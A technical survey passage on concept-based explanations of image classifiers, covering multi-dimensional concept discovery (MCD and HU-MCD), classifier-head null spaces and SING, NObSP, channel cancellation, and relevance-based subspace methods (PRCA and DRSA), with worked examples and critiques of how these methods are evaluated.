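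Random subspaces provide a baseline for η. The squared components of w along any F perpendicular axes in F dimensions add up to |w|². If the axes are oriented at random, each accounts for 1/F of that total on average, by symmetry. A random subspace with k dimensions therefore has an average η of k/F. In a ResNet-50, where F is 2,048, it takes about 1,024 random directions to reach 0.5.

Concepts fitted to activations can easily beat this baseline. Each gradient step in training changes w by a weighted sum of activation vectors, so w tends to lie among the directions that activations occupy. Principal components of the same activations are a more demanding baseline.

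MCD also splits w among the individual concepts, and it measures each concept's global relevance to the class as the length of its part divided by |w|. The squares of these numbers add up to η if the concepts are perpendicular, but not necessarily if they are slanted. In the example, the oblique split of w gives (1, −4, 0) to C₁ and (0, 3, 3) to C₂. Both parts are longer than w because they largely cancel along neuron 2. Multiplying them by φ gives contributions of −10 and 12, which sum to 2, whereas splitting the activations along the same subspaces gave 0 and 2. Both calculations satisfy completeness, and they agree when the subspaces are perpendicular. They can differ when the subspaces are slanted, and then it matters that a concept's global score comes from splitting w, while its share of a particular logit comes from splitting the activations.

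### Ten ImageNet classes

Vielhaben and colleagues tested MCD on three networks and ten ImageNet classes, including airliner, zebra, golden retriever and police van. ResNet50 and ResNet50v2 have the same architecture, but ResNet50v2 was trained with a newer procedure. The third network, Swin, is a vision transformer. Like the two convolutional networks, it averages over positions before its head, so the split applies to it without changes.

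As an example, they explain ResNet50v2's output for a photograph of a police van, using enough concepts to reach η = 0.5. Based on the prototypes, they label the five concepts "windows and livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tyres". The two concepts involving livery supply most of the logit. All five concepts raise the logit, and only the complement, which mainly covers the background, lowers it. A map of the total contribution at each position would have highlighted the van without separating its livery from its lights.

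SSCCD had found similar concepts for this class in other networks. In an earlier layer of ResNet50, livery and windows ranked first and emergency lights second. VGG16 had livery, windows and tyres but no concept for the lights. Vielhaben and colleagues (2022) take this difference as a hint that the networks use different strategies. The evidence is weak because they fixed the number of concepts at five for both networks, so lights could have been the sixth in VGG16. Lights could also have been part of its livery concept.

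Vielhaben and colleagues compared methods of finding concepts by counting how many concepts each one needs to reach η = 0.5 in ResNet50v2. One variant of MCD replaces the sparse clustering with k-means. Another starts with the subspace that raises η most and makes each later one perpendicular to those already chosen. The third alternative is a version of an earlier method, Invertible Concept-based Explanations (ICE), that uses single principal components. In the table, the total dimensions are the product of the first two columns, and the angle is the root mean square of the principal angles, which measure how far two subspaces diverge in each of their dimensions.

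| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions | η of a random subspace of that size | Angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 0.10 | 68° |
| MCD, perpendicular | 4.8 | 44.2 | about 212 | 0.10 | 90° |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | about 202 | 0.10 | 48° |
| ICE, principal components | 146.7 | 1 | about 147 | 0.07 | 90° |

Vielhaben and colleagues emphasize that ICE needs 30 times as many concepts as MCD, and 147 concepts are a lot to read. But principal components need fewer directions than MCD to cover half of the squared weights, so MCD's list is shorter because it groups directions together, not because it finds directions that matter more to the head. All the methods do about five to seven times better than random subspaces of the same size. MCD's advantage over principal components is the grouping, and we can't tell from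 η whether the grouping is right.

Two random 44-dimensional subspaces in this layer would be more than 80 degrees apart on the same measure, so concepts at 68 degrees are more similar than expected by chance. This fits the argument that parts of one animal or vehicle should have related directions. Because the subspaces are not orthogonal, the split is oblique in practice, and each concept's contribution depends on which other concepts are on the list.

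A concept's dimension counts the independent ways in which the activations in a cluster vary, which can differ from the number of neurons involved. A 44-dimensional concept could consist of 44 neuron axes, but even a single direction can mix all 2,048 neurons. Projecting each neuron's axis onto a subspace and squaring the length of the result would show how the subspace is spread over neurons. These squared lengths always add up to the dimension. For the plane C₁ they are 1, 1 and 0, so the concept consists of two whole neurons. For the line C₂ they are 0, ½ and ½, so two neurons share a single dimension. Vielhaben and colleagues report dimensions and angles but not this spread, so their results support concepts with several dimensions but don't show how many neurons each one involves.

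The three networks differ sharply in η. With five concepts for the beach wagon class, ResNet50 reached 0.89 and Swin 0.84, but ResNet50v2 only 0.49. Averaged over the ten classes, three concepts in ResNet50 covered more of the weights than thirty did in ResNet50v2. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the newer training procedure produced a richer feature space. The example with the silent neuron suggests that ResNet50v2 may instead put more of its weight on directions that images of the class rarely activate, perhaps to reject other classes. Choosing between these explanations would require examining the activations. The visual evidence does not help, because the paper describes ResNet50v2's concepts as broader than ResNet50's when discussing the images but as narrower in its summary.

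Comparisons with Swin must also account for the size of its last layer. That layer has 768 dimensions, so 200 random directions would reach η = 0.26, compared with 0.10 in a ResNet-50. If concept subspaces with the same number of dimensions scored equally in both models, the concepts would have improved less on random directions in Swin.

### Starting from image segments

A map from the last layer of a ResNet-50 is only a few cells wide. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object that this makes MCD's maps blocky and ambiguous, and that Vielhaben and colleagues never measured whether people understand the concepts. Their version, HU-MCD, derives its subspaces from image regions, which it cuts out with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network. It passes each region through the classifier with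 a masking scheme that suppresses activity caused only by the hidden pixels, then clusters the regions' activation vectors as MCD does.

HU-MCD keeps the split, the complement and the completeness relation unchanged. It sets the number of clusters from the average number of regions per image, which gives a range from 11 clusters for airliners to 20 for police vans. With these clusters, η ranges from 0.65 for airliners to 0.79 for police vans, according to the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Without the dimensions of the subspaces, one cannot tell how far these values of η are above chance.

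### Deleting concepts from the picture

Vielhaben and colleagues also compared the methods by removing concepts from images and measuring the drop in ResNet50v2's accuracy. They divided each image into one region per concept by assigning every position to the concept most active there. They then used an algorithm that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels to paint over the regions, except the complement's, starting with the most relevant concept. Because the regions differ in size between methods, they plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed.

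This comparison included Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which clusters the activations of image segments and treats each concept as one direction. ACE does not score how much a concept matters in a single image, so its concepts were deleted in order of a class-wide score.

With ICE and the perpendicular variant of MCD, accuracy dropped after the first deletion and then levelled off. In a photograph of a golden retriever, both methods put the head and the fur into one concept, whereas standard MCD separated them. Accuracy fell more steeply with standard MCD than with the k-means variant or ACE.

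Vielhaben and colleagues point out that an explanation with a single concept covering the whole object would give the steepest possible curve. They therefore look for a steep fall that continues over several concepts. This criterion is sensible, but it means that the curve alone does not determine which explanation is best. The result for the perpendicular variant also follows partly from its construction, since its first subspace keeps everything it shares with the others and the later ones get what remains. Still, the test adds information that η does not, because standard MCD and the perpendicular variant need the same number of concepts to reach 0.5.

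The test deletes pixels to evaluate an explanation about subspaces. Each position in the last layer responds to a large part of the image, so painting over a van's windows changes the activation vectors at many positions and along every concept, including the complement. Removing the subspace itself would be no more informative, because at this layer the logit would simply change by the contribution already computed for that subspace. The curves show that regions where high-scoring concepts dominate matter for the classification, but a method that found the right regions and the wrong subspaces could do just as well on this test.

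The filling algorithm is another source of doubt. Vielhaben and colleagues (2022) had already warned that this test's scores may depend strongly on how the gaps are filled and may be unreliable for heavily covered images. In their experiment, accuracy rose slightly after the last concept was removed. The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* reports clearly better deletion curves for HU-MCD with its own masking scheme than when the hidden areas are filled with a baseline colour. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that there is no agreed way to delete one concept without affecting others, and that a network's response to unnatural inputs is weak evidence of how it handles natural ones.

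### Leaving out the complement

Kumar and Ahuja instead measure how well the concepts shown to a user reproduce the logits. For MCD, they keep the concept contributions and set the complement's contribution to zero, because they consider the complement uninterpretable. Vielhaben and colleagues, however, display the complement with maps and prototypes, like any other concept. But in ResNet50v2 at η = 0.5, the complement has more than 1,800 dimensions, and "mainly background" gives little detail about such a large space.

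With this choice, the error in a logit is exactly the complement's contribution, so the benchmark measures how much MCD's completeness depends on the complement. Kumar and Ahuja fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs in 101 classes, and used each method to find five concepts per class. MCD's average absolute error over all images and all 101 logits was 2.60 points. The error was 3.33 for ICE, 1.97 for HU-MCD, and 3.17 for an explanation made of random directions with random importances.

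Most of these logits belong to classes that are absent from the picture. MCD fits the subspaces for "piano" only to images of pianos, so when the picture shows a crocodile, the complement has to account for whatever those subspaces miss. The concepts do much better for the class that the network predicts. The highest logit stayed the highest in 99.4 percent of images, but the correct weight directions combined with random importances already reached 97.5 percent in the same network. After softmax, 43 percent of the probability was on the wrong classes.

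Kumar and Ahuja credit MCD's advantage over ICE to its subspaces, which explain more of the model with the same number of concepts. However, the comparison doesn't equalize the number of dimensions. Five subspaces can have hundreds of coefficients in total, while five ICE concepts have five. As the number of concepts grew, only the errors of MCD and HU-MCD fell steadily, and both levelled off.

The size of the complement's activation is a poor guide to its contribution to the logit. If φ⊥ has length 10 and η is 0.5, that contribution can be anywhere between −7.1|w| and 7.1|w|. Kůr and colleagues compared real errors with a similar limit, |w| times the length of the part of φ that an approximation leaves out. They fitted principal components, k-means, sparse autoencoders and two other methods to a ResNet-50, with 5, 25 or 50 concepts each. For approximations made just before the head, the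 logit errors were about a quarter of the limit, largely because the missing parts of φ lay mostly in directions to which the head is insensitive. They did not test MCD, but its complement may also contain much activation that hardly affects any logit.

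## Directions the classifier head ignores, and contributions that overlap

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet represents each image as a vector φ of 2,048 features, which its classifier head maps to 1,000 logits. The logits are Wφ plus the biases, where each row of W is the weight vector of one class. A direction d is in the head's null space if Wd = 0, which means that moving φ along d leaves every logit unchanged. Each class imposes one linear condition on d, and at most 1,000 of these conditions are independent, so the null space has at least 2,048 − 1,000 = 1,048 dimensions.

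A network with 768 features, such as the Swin model in the MCD experiments, has fewer features than conditions. In general, only d = 0 then satisfies all the conditions, so the head has no exact null space, only directions with small weights. The singular value decomposition of W gives a set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how far the logit vector moves when φ moves one unit along each. This distance is the direction's singular value. In the ResNet-50, it is exactly zero for at least 1,048 directions. With 768 features, the singular values get small but normally stay above zero, so separating ignored directions from used ones requires a chosen cut-off.

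Far more directions leave a single logit unchanged than leave the whole head's output unchanged. Any direction perpendicular to a class's weight vector w has no effect on that class's logit, and in a ResNet-50 these directions span 2,047 dimensions. Most of them affect the logit of some other class.

Suppose the running example, with φ = (2, 3, 1) and w = (1, −1, 3), has a second class with weights (2, −2, 1). The two logits are 2 and −1, and the head's null space is the line along (1, 1, 0). Removing the part of φ on that line, (2.5, 2.5, 0), leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1) and changes neither logit. But the three neurons' contributions to the first logit change from 2, −3 and 3 to −0.5, −0.5 and 3, because the removed part had added 2.5 to the first neuron's contribution and subtracted 2.5 from the second's. A list of neuron contributions can therefore include apparent evidence for and against a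 class that is due to a part of φ with no effect on the logits.

### What SING finds in the null space

In *Make it SING* (CVPR 2026), Yadid, Levi and colleagues try to describe the ignored part in words. Their method, SING, uses CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. For each classifier, they fit a linear map, the translator, from its last-layer features to CLIP's image vectors. They then translate φ with and without its null-space part and compare the results.

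The Image Score is the angle between the two translations. The Attribute Score is the angle between the translation and a text, such as "an image of a porcupine", before the removal minus the same angle after it. If the angle falls from 70 to 67 degrees, the Attribute Score is 3, which means the null-space part had been moving the representation away from "porcupine". A negative score means it had been moving the representation closer. The method's demonstration page, *SING*, counts an Image Score above 12 degrees, or an Attribute Score above 4 or below -4, as substantial leakage of meaning into the null space.

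Yadid and colleagues think a classifier should have a high Image Score and an Attribute Score near zero for the true class, because it should ignore backgrounds and colours but not the features that identify the class. They compared five ImageNet classifiers on 10,000 feature vectors each. DinoViT, a vision transformer with self-supervised pretraining, had the highest ratio of Image Score to Attribute Score, and ResNeXt101, a convolutional network, had the lowest. For individual classes, DinoViT's Attribute Scores mostly stayed within 1 degree of zero. ResNet-50's were larger and varied more, with porcupines and sports cars among the worst classes.

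In a second experiment they added a null-space component instead of removing one. They moved the features of sports cars towards "an image of a jellyfish", using only null-space directions, until the Image Score reached 40 degrees. The angle to the jellyfish text changed by 5.0 degrees in DinoViT, 9.2 in BiT-ResNet, and between 11 and 12.4 in ResNeXt101, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet, while the logits still corresponded to a sports car.

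The size of the null space could explain part of DinoViT's lead. The published code takes 1,024 features from DinoViT by default, which guarantees only 24 null dimensions, compared with 1,048 in ResNet-50. A randomly oriented vector would have about 2 percent of its squared length in DinoViT's null space and 51 percent in ResNet-50's. Removing the null-space part of a vector therefore changes less in DinoViT, and a search for a jellyfish direction has fewer directions to choose from. The ratio of the two scores is less affected because removing a small part shrinks both. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt101 both have 2,048 features, so the difference between them needs another explanation. Yadid and colleagues do not report the size of the null space for each model.

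The translator also adds uncertainty. In a validation set of 2,000 images, the average cosine similarity between translated features and CLIP's own vectors was 0.895, an angle of about 27 degrees. Leakage is only a few degrees, although errors that affect both translations equally will cancel. Reassuringly, the ratio ranked the five models in the same order when EVA02, another vision-language model, replaced CLIP. Another problem is that removing the null-space part can make some of ResNet-50's pooled features negative, as in the example above. No image could produce such a vector, so the translator was not trained on any.

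Leakage can also occur when the classifier has the information. If a network stores "spines" along two directions and the head uses only one, the other can give a high Attribute Score without reducing accuracy.

### Concepts found without consulting the head

Methods that choose units from activations alone, such as principal component analysis, clustering and autoencoders trained only on reconstruction error, can pick directions that contribute nothing to a class. They can find a coherent concept, with convincing example images, that lies in the classifier head's null space and so affects no class.

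Directions that lie only partly in the null space are harder to notice. In the two-class example, take a concept along (1, 1, 0.2). Its null-space part, (1, 1, 0), accounts for 98 percent of its squared length, so the images that score highest on the concept are mostly those with a lot of (1, 1, 0). Yet each unit of the concept adds 0.6 points to the first logit, all from the third coordinate. A label based on those images would therefore describe a property that the contribution doesn't measure.

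One remedy is to remove the null-space part before looking for concepts, which changes no logit. This is sensible for explaining a classification, but for describing what the network represents, it discards content that a new head, trained for other classes, might use. MCD's orthogonal complement differs from the null space in that it can contribute to a logit, but the two overlap. In ResNet50v2 at η = 0.5, the complement has about 1,836 of the 2,048 dimensions, so it must share more than 800 with the null space. Much of the seemingly unexplained activation in the complement has no effect on any class.

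### Overlap between features across many images

MCD splits one activation vector at a time, and its subspaces overlap when they point in similar directions. *NObSP*, a preprint by Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), deals with another kind of overlap, between features whose values rise and fall together from image to image. Neurons can overlap heavily in this way even though their axes are always perpendicular in activation space.

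NObSP treats the logits of one class over N images as a vector in N dimensions. To find what feature k can account for, the method runs the network on inputs where only k keeps its real value and all other features are set to a baseline. Each last-layer unit's activations over these N inputs form a vector, and these vectors span a subspace for k. A second run, in which only k is set to its baseline, gives a reference subspace. The contribution of k is the oblique projection of the logit vector onto the subspace for k along the reference subspace.

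Suppose a model computes 2x₁ + x₂, and over three images x₁ is (1, −1, 0) and x₂ is (1, 0, −1). The outputs are (3, −2, −1). Projecting the outputs orthogonally onto each feature separately gives 2.5x₁ and 2x₂, which counts the shared variation twice. Oblique projections recover the model's two terms, 2x₁ and x₂.

Features that act only in combination leave an interaction remainder. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) for features that are either 0 or 1 responds only when both are present. Either feature alone produces an output of 0, so NObSP assigns the whole response to the remainder. Shapley values, a common alternative from game theory, would divide it between the two features. On synthetic data made by adding up known functions of single variables, NObSP recovered those functions slightly better than KernelSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values. Their average scores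 were 0.989 and 0.966, where 1 is perfect.

For convolutional networks, Caicedo and colleagues use the pooled channels as features and drop the remainder, since a linear head has no interactions. The logit is then already a sum of terms wₖφₖ. If no channel's list of values is a linear combination of the others', projecting onto channel k along the rest returns wₖφₖ, apart from the choice of baseline and a small regularization term. The oblique projection therefore has no double counting to correct, and its result is essentially the same as dividing the logit neuron by neuron.

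Caicedo and colleagues compared raw activations with vectors of channel contributions on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For each validation image, they found the eight nearest neighbours among the training images and measured purity, the average share of neighbours from the right class. Purity was 0.654 with raw activations and 0.713 with channel contributions. Some rise is expected, because the contributions are activations multiplied by the weights of the predicted class, so they already depend on the prediction. The preprint is inconsistent about which class is the right one. It defines purity using the predicted class, but its explanation of the low scores makes sense only for the true class.

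In one example, the network mistook a picket fence for a space heater with 90 percent confidence. The image's four nearest neighbours by contribution, which takes the prediction into account, were all space heaters, while the four nearest by raw activation included two picket fences.

The second test masked image regions in the order given by a contribution map and averaged the drop in the class probability. Across six datasets and four networks, NObSP's maps scored 0.594, and maps from Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, scored 0.606. The gap is small but statistically clear, and NObSP had the advantage of calibration on the same validation split. NObSP's maps used only positive contributions.

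Neither test provides much evidence about semantic concepts. The units are single, unlabelled channels, so a concept spread over many channels remains split. Neighbours of the same class may be similar for many reasons, and the masking test evaluates image regions rather than concepts.

### Positive and negative channels that cancel

A logit can be the balance of large contributions for and against a class. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) argues that the positive and negative channels both carry the whole scene, most of which cancels when the head adds them up. If so, the channels are not divided into positive ones that respond to the object and negative ones that respond to everything else.

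Shu turns each channel into a picture by sending the channel's activations backwards through the frozen network, using the network's derivatives for the input image. Between stages, small correctors normalize the signal and apply a learned scale and offset. The only training objective is for the channel pictures, weighted by activation strength, to add up to the input image. Shu then adds the pictures again, this time using the weights of a class.

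Shu tested ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, on photographs of birds. In both the sum of the positively weighted pictures and the sum of the negatively weighted ones, 42.5 percent of the squared pixel values fell on the bird. Birds and pets fill roughly 40 to 55 percent of the image area in the two datasets Shu used, so neither sum is concentrated on the object. Adding the two sums together raised the share on the bird to 72.2 percent.

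The explanation writes each channel picture as Vᵢ = CᵢB + δᵢ, where B is a scene common to all channels, Cᵢ its strength in channel i, and δᵢ whatever is particular to that channel. The weighted sum is then

Σ wᵢVᵢ = B Σ wᵢCᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ

If Σ wᵢCᵢ is close to zero, the scene cancels out of the weighted sum and the differences remain. For instance, suppose one channel has the value 11 on the bird and 10 on the background, and another has 9 on the bird and 10 on the background. Each channel's energy is spread about evenly over the image, but with weights of 1 and −1, their weighted sum is 2 on the bird and 0 on the background. The common part behaves like (1, 1, 0) in the two-class example, where two neurons made large opposite contributions because of something the head ignores.

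The pictures do share a pattern. On the bird photographs, a single pattern per image accounted for 77 percent of the pictures' squared size, against at most 15 percent in randomized controls. After Shu subtracted the average picture, the figure fell to 13 percent, no higher than in the controls. This supports the idea of a shared scene but provides little information about the differences between the pictures, which in this account carry the evidence for the class.

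It is less clear that the scene belongs to the channels. All the backward signals pass through the same early layers, where the derivatives depend on the image, so these layers could add the scene to every picture. The class sum also differs from the logit. The correctors normalize each picture, which removes most of the difference between strong and weak activations, and the sum then weights each picture by wᵢ instead of the contribution wᵢφᵢ. A channel that is barely active can therefore count as much as one that dominates the logit. Cancellation in these pictures suggests cancellation in the logit but does not measure it. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, adding the two groups did not raise the object's share above that of both groups.

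Shu also tests channels directly by removing them. In one experiment, Shu marked the tail in a single photograph of a Birman cat and ranked channels by how much of their picture's energy fell inside the mark. Setting the top 70 percent to zero lowered the average probability of "Birman" on the test images to 0.61, compared with 0.83 for random channels and 0.88 for the lowest-ranked. The ranking evidently finds channels that matter for this class. But the experiment used only one region of one cat and didn't compare this ranking with one by wᵢφᵢ, so we can't tell whether the channels matter because of the tail.

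The other experiments select a small set of channels to keep. Shu's rule, CovVol, adds channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose average activation has the most variance across a dataset that the channels already chosen don't explain. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ConvNeXt-Base had an accuracy of 88.2 percent with all 1,024 channels and 87.5 percent with the tenth that CovVol chose. Random tenths did equally well. With 2 percent of the channels, accuracy was 82.2 percent for CovVol, 80.7 percent for random choice and 80.2 percent for the most active channels. CovVol's advantage over random choice was much larger for a ResNet-50 classifying dog breeds, where 2 percent of the channels gave 81.2 percent accuracy with CovVol and 54.9 percent with random choice.

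Shu trained a new linear classifier for every subset, so these accuracies measure the information in the channels, not what the original head uses. They also don't test the cancellation account, since CovVol uses neither the pictures nor the class weights and would work on any layer with redundant channels. But if a random tenth of the channels, about a hundred, can separate the classes almost as well as all 1,024, the information is spread widely, and the channels at the top of a contribution list may rank there because of how the head happened to distribute its weights.

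When channels are grouped into a larger unit, their total contribution can hide that some channels have positive effects and others negative ones. Contribution Decomposition (CODEC), which learns its dictionary from contributions, therefore keeps positive and negative effects separate.

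## Subspaces chosen by relevance at earlier layers

The last layer of a network is convenient for dividing a logit, but its maps are coarse. They are 7 by 7 in a ResNet-50, while those of Conv4_3, the tenth of the thirteen convolutional layers in VGG16, are 28 by 28. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, by Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, divides logits among subspaces of such earlier layers. They choose the subspaces by their contribution to the logit, which they call relevance, whereas MCD clusters activations without using the class weights.

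### Weights that change from image to image

At the last layer, one fixed weight vector w turns every activation vector into a logit. Earlier layers feed into more layers with activation functions, so no single w works for every image. Suppose the rest of a network computes a logit from two neurons' activations as ReLU(a₁ − a₂). For an image with activations (4, 1), the logit is 3, and near this point the network acts like a weighted sum with weights 1 and −1. For an image with activations (1, 3), the logit is 0 and small changes to either activation have no effect, so both weights are 0.

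An attribution method supplies the missing weights for one image at a time, but a neuron's contribution then no longer predicts how the logit changes when that neuron is removed. At (4, 1) the two neurons contribute 4 and −1, but setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the logit by only 3. At (1, 3) neuron 2 contributes nothing, but removing it would raise the logit from 0 to 1.

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues mostly use *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the logit backwards through the network as relevance. At each neuron, LRP divides the relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they added to the neuron's value. If two inputs add 5 and −4 to a neuron with relevance 1, the basic rule gives them relevances of 5 and −4. The variant LRP-γ first multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ. With γ = 1, the contributions become 10 and −4, and the inputs receive about 1.67 and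 −0.67. An LRP explanation therefore depends on the chosen rule as well as on the network.

Both rules keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer, a property that *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) singles out as important. Strictly, this holds only for neurons without biases, because a bias also receives a share of the relevance.

### From the logit to subspaces, and from subspaces to pixels

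The explanation first attributes the logit y to K subspaces of the chosen layer, which gives each subspace a contribution R_k. It then attributes each R_k to the pixels of the image, which gives R_pk, the joint contribution of pixel p and subspace k. With LRP, this second step is a backward pass that lets only the relevance of subspace k through. Conditional relevance propagation, an earlier technique, does the same with chosen channels.

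Adding up the K heatmaps pixel by pixel gives the standard LRP heatmap. With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, the total over all heatmaps and pixels still equals the logit if the network outputs zero for the baseline, but the heatmaps may not add up to the standard one at each pixel. Both methods would require a nested calculation that takes a lot of compute, and the shortcut that avoids it does not preserve the pixel-by-pixel match.

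A standard heatmap of VGG16's logit for a basketball photograph mixes all the evidence together. Four subspaces at Conv4_3 separate this evidence into the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. Subspace clustering had also separated shirts from the ball for this class.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) extends this accounting to several layers at once. It assigns a relevance to each *walk*, a path with one neuron per layer, and the relevances of all walks sum to 1. The joint relevance of two neurons is the sum over all walks that pass through both. If that sum is 0.06 and the later neuron has relevance 0.2, then 30 percent of the relevance flowing through the later neuron also flows through the earlier one. Relevances combine like probabilities, except that they can be negative, so such a share can exceed 100 percent. In these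 terms, R_pk is a joint relevance, and summing it over pixels gives R_k.

To find R_k, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues insert a virtual layer that multiplies the activation vector a by the transpose of an orthogonal matrix U and then by U, which returns a unchanged. The columns of U form K blocks U₁, …, U_K, and each block spans one subspace. The coordinates of a in subspace k are U_kᵀa, and the projection of a onto that subspace is U_kU_kᵀa.

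LRP has already given each neuron j a relevance R_j. Define c_j = R_j/a_j for active neurons and c_j = 0 for the rest. If subspace k supplies a certain fraction of a_j, it receives the same fraction of R_j. Summing over neurons gives

R_k = Σⱼ (U_kU_kᵀa)ⱼ cⱼ = (U_kᵀa)ᵀ(U_kᵀc)

The vector c, called the *context vector*, takes the place of w. At the last layer, LRP's basic rule gives c = w for the active neurons, so the formula reduces to multiplying each part of the activation vector by the class weights. If the attribution method multiplies gradients by activations, c is the gradient. With Integrated Gradients, c is the average gradient along the path from zero to a. Shapley values don't fit the formula, so Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues compute one Shapley value per channel and then use LRP's rule to divide it among the subspaces.

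The subspaces are perpendicular and together span the layer, so the matrices U_kU_kᵀ add up to the identity. The contributions then add up to a·c, the total relevance of the neurons. As at the last layer, this holds for any choice of U, even a random one.

### The subspace with the largest contribution

*Principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) looks for the d-dimensional subspace that contributes most to a class logit, averaged over a set of images:

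maximize E[(Uᵀa)ᵀ(Uᵀc)] subject to UᵀU = I

For a single direction u, the quantity to maximize is uᵀE[acᵀ]u. Replacing E[acᵀ] with half of the symmetric matrix

Σ = E[acᵀ + caᵀ]

leaves this quantity unchanged. The solution is then a standard eigenvalue problem: the best d directions are the eigenvectors of Σ with the d largest eigenvalues. Each direction captures half its eigenvalue.

Take two images with a = (4, 1) and a = (2, 2), and let c = (0, 1) for both, so the logit is simply the value of neuron 2. The contributions total 1 and 2, with a mean of 1.5. The mean activation vector is (3, 1.5), and

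Σ = [0 3; 3 3]

with eigenvalues of about 4.85 and −1.85. Here is how PRCA's first direction compares with others, including the first direction of uncentred PCA, which doesn't subtract the mean activation before looking for the largest variation:

| Direction | Mean contribution | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| PRCA, (0.53, 0.85) | 2.43 | −0.93 |
| Neuron 2, (0, 1) | 1.50 | 0 |
| Uncentred PCA, (0.92, 0.40) | 1.33 | 0.17 |
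| Neuron 1, (1, 0) | 0 | 1.50 |

PRCA does better than PCA, whose direction lies mostly along neuron 1 because that neuron is more active, even though it doesn't affect the logit. But PRCA's direction captures more than the whole logit, so the remainder is negative. Neuron 2 would have explained the logit exactly. PRCA's direction tilts towards neuron 1 because this raises u·a by more than it lowers u·c. The most relevant direction in PRCA's sense can therefore differ from the one that determines the logit.

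The context vector in this example is constant, which leaves PRCA little to find. If ā is the mean activation vector, then Σ = ācᵀ + cāᵀ, and its only eigenvalues that can differ from zero are

ā·c + |ā||c| and ā·c − |ā||c|

For one class at a linear head, at most one eigenvalue is positive, because |ā·c| cannot exceed |ā||c|. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue lies halfway between the directions of ā and c. Adding further directions cannot increase the captured contribution, and the variation of activations around their mean does not affect the result.

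PRCA can help most when c varies between images. If the first image had c = (1, 0) and the second kept c = (0, 1), the eigenvalues would be about 4.80 and 1.20. Both directions would contribute positively, by 2.40 and 0.60, which add up to the new mean of 3.

Overshooting also happens in real networks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* reports the average relevance that a single direction captures, over 50 ImageNet classes. VGG16-TV is the VGG16 from the TorchVision library, and NFNet-F0 is a newer convolutional network:

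| | VGG16-TV, LRP | NFNet-F0, LRP | VGG16-TV, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 11.47 | 6.57 | 17.22 |
| PRCA | 13.63 | 11.29 | 44.69 |
| Uncentred PCA | 1.81 | −2.22 | 21.81 |
| One channel | 0.97 | 0.30 | 1.11 |
| Random direction | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The random value for VGG16-TV with LRP matches chance, since a 512th of 11.47 is about 0.02. The best single channel captures much more, but still only 8 percent of the total, so the relevance for these classes is spread over many channels. In NFNet-F0, the first principal component counts against the class on average, which shows that a method that uses only activations can choose a badly wrong direction.

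PRCA's remainder is −2.16 for VGG16-TV with LRP and −27.47 with Shapley values. The two-neuron example also has a negative remainder, although it has no inhibition. The remainder is negative whenever the top direction lies between a and c instead of along c, so a negative remainder alone isn't evidence of inhibition. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues may still be partly right to suggest that the activations contain an inhibitory signal that PRCA leaves out.

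The remainder can also hold something the network needs. In *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) use PRCA in SubDistill, a method for training a small network to copy a large one on a few classes. They measure relevance to the margin between the top two classes instead of to one logit. They projected a ResNet18's activations onto larger and larger PRCA subspaces and measured its accuracy on ImageNet's domestic cats. Accuracy levelled off early and recovered fully only after they added directions with negative eigenvalues. With only the leading directions, the network could still recognise two cat classes with large margins, but its accuracy on the others was close to zero.

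The remedy is to reward directions for large values of a or c as well as for high relevance. With the right weighting, every direction's score is at least zero, and about 100 dimensions restored the original accuracy. The modified analysis no longer maximizes relevance alone, and at one extreme setting of its parameter it becomes PCA.

### Several subspaces with their own images

A single subspace can't separate a ball from a court. *Disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA) divides the whole layer into K subspaces at once. If R⁺ₖₙ is the contribution of subspace k to the logit of image n, with negative values set to zero, DRSA solves

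maximize M⁰·⁵ₖ M²ₙ [R⁺ₖₙ] subject to UᵀU = I

where Mᵖ raises values to the power p, averages them and takes the p-th root. With p = 2 the average favours large values, so a subspace scores well if it matters a lot for some images. With p = 0.5 it favours balance, so no subspace can take everything. Suppose two images each have a logit of 4, and two subspaces divide it in one of these ways:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Objective |
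|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace takes all | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| One subspace per image | 4, 0 | 0, 4 | 2.83 |
| Opposed shares | 10, −6 | −6, 10 | 7.07 |

The first three rows show why DRSA finds specialized subspaces. The last row shows a weakness of its objective. The objective doesn't penalize negative contributions, so large contributions that cancel score higher than small ones that don't. How much cancellation is possible depends on the network. If c is a positive multiple of a, every contribution is positive, so none can cancel. In general, no subspace can receive more than half of a·c + |a||c|, so more cancellation is possible as the angle between a and c grows.

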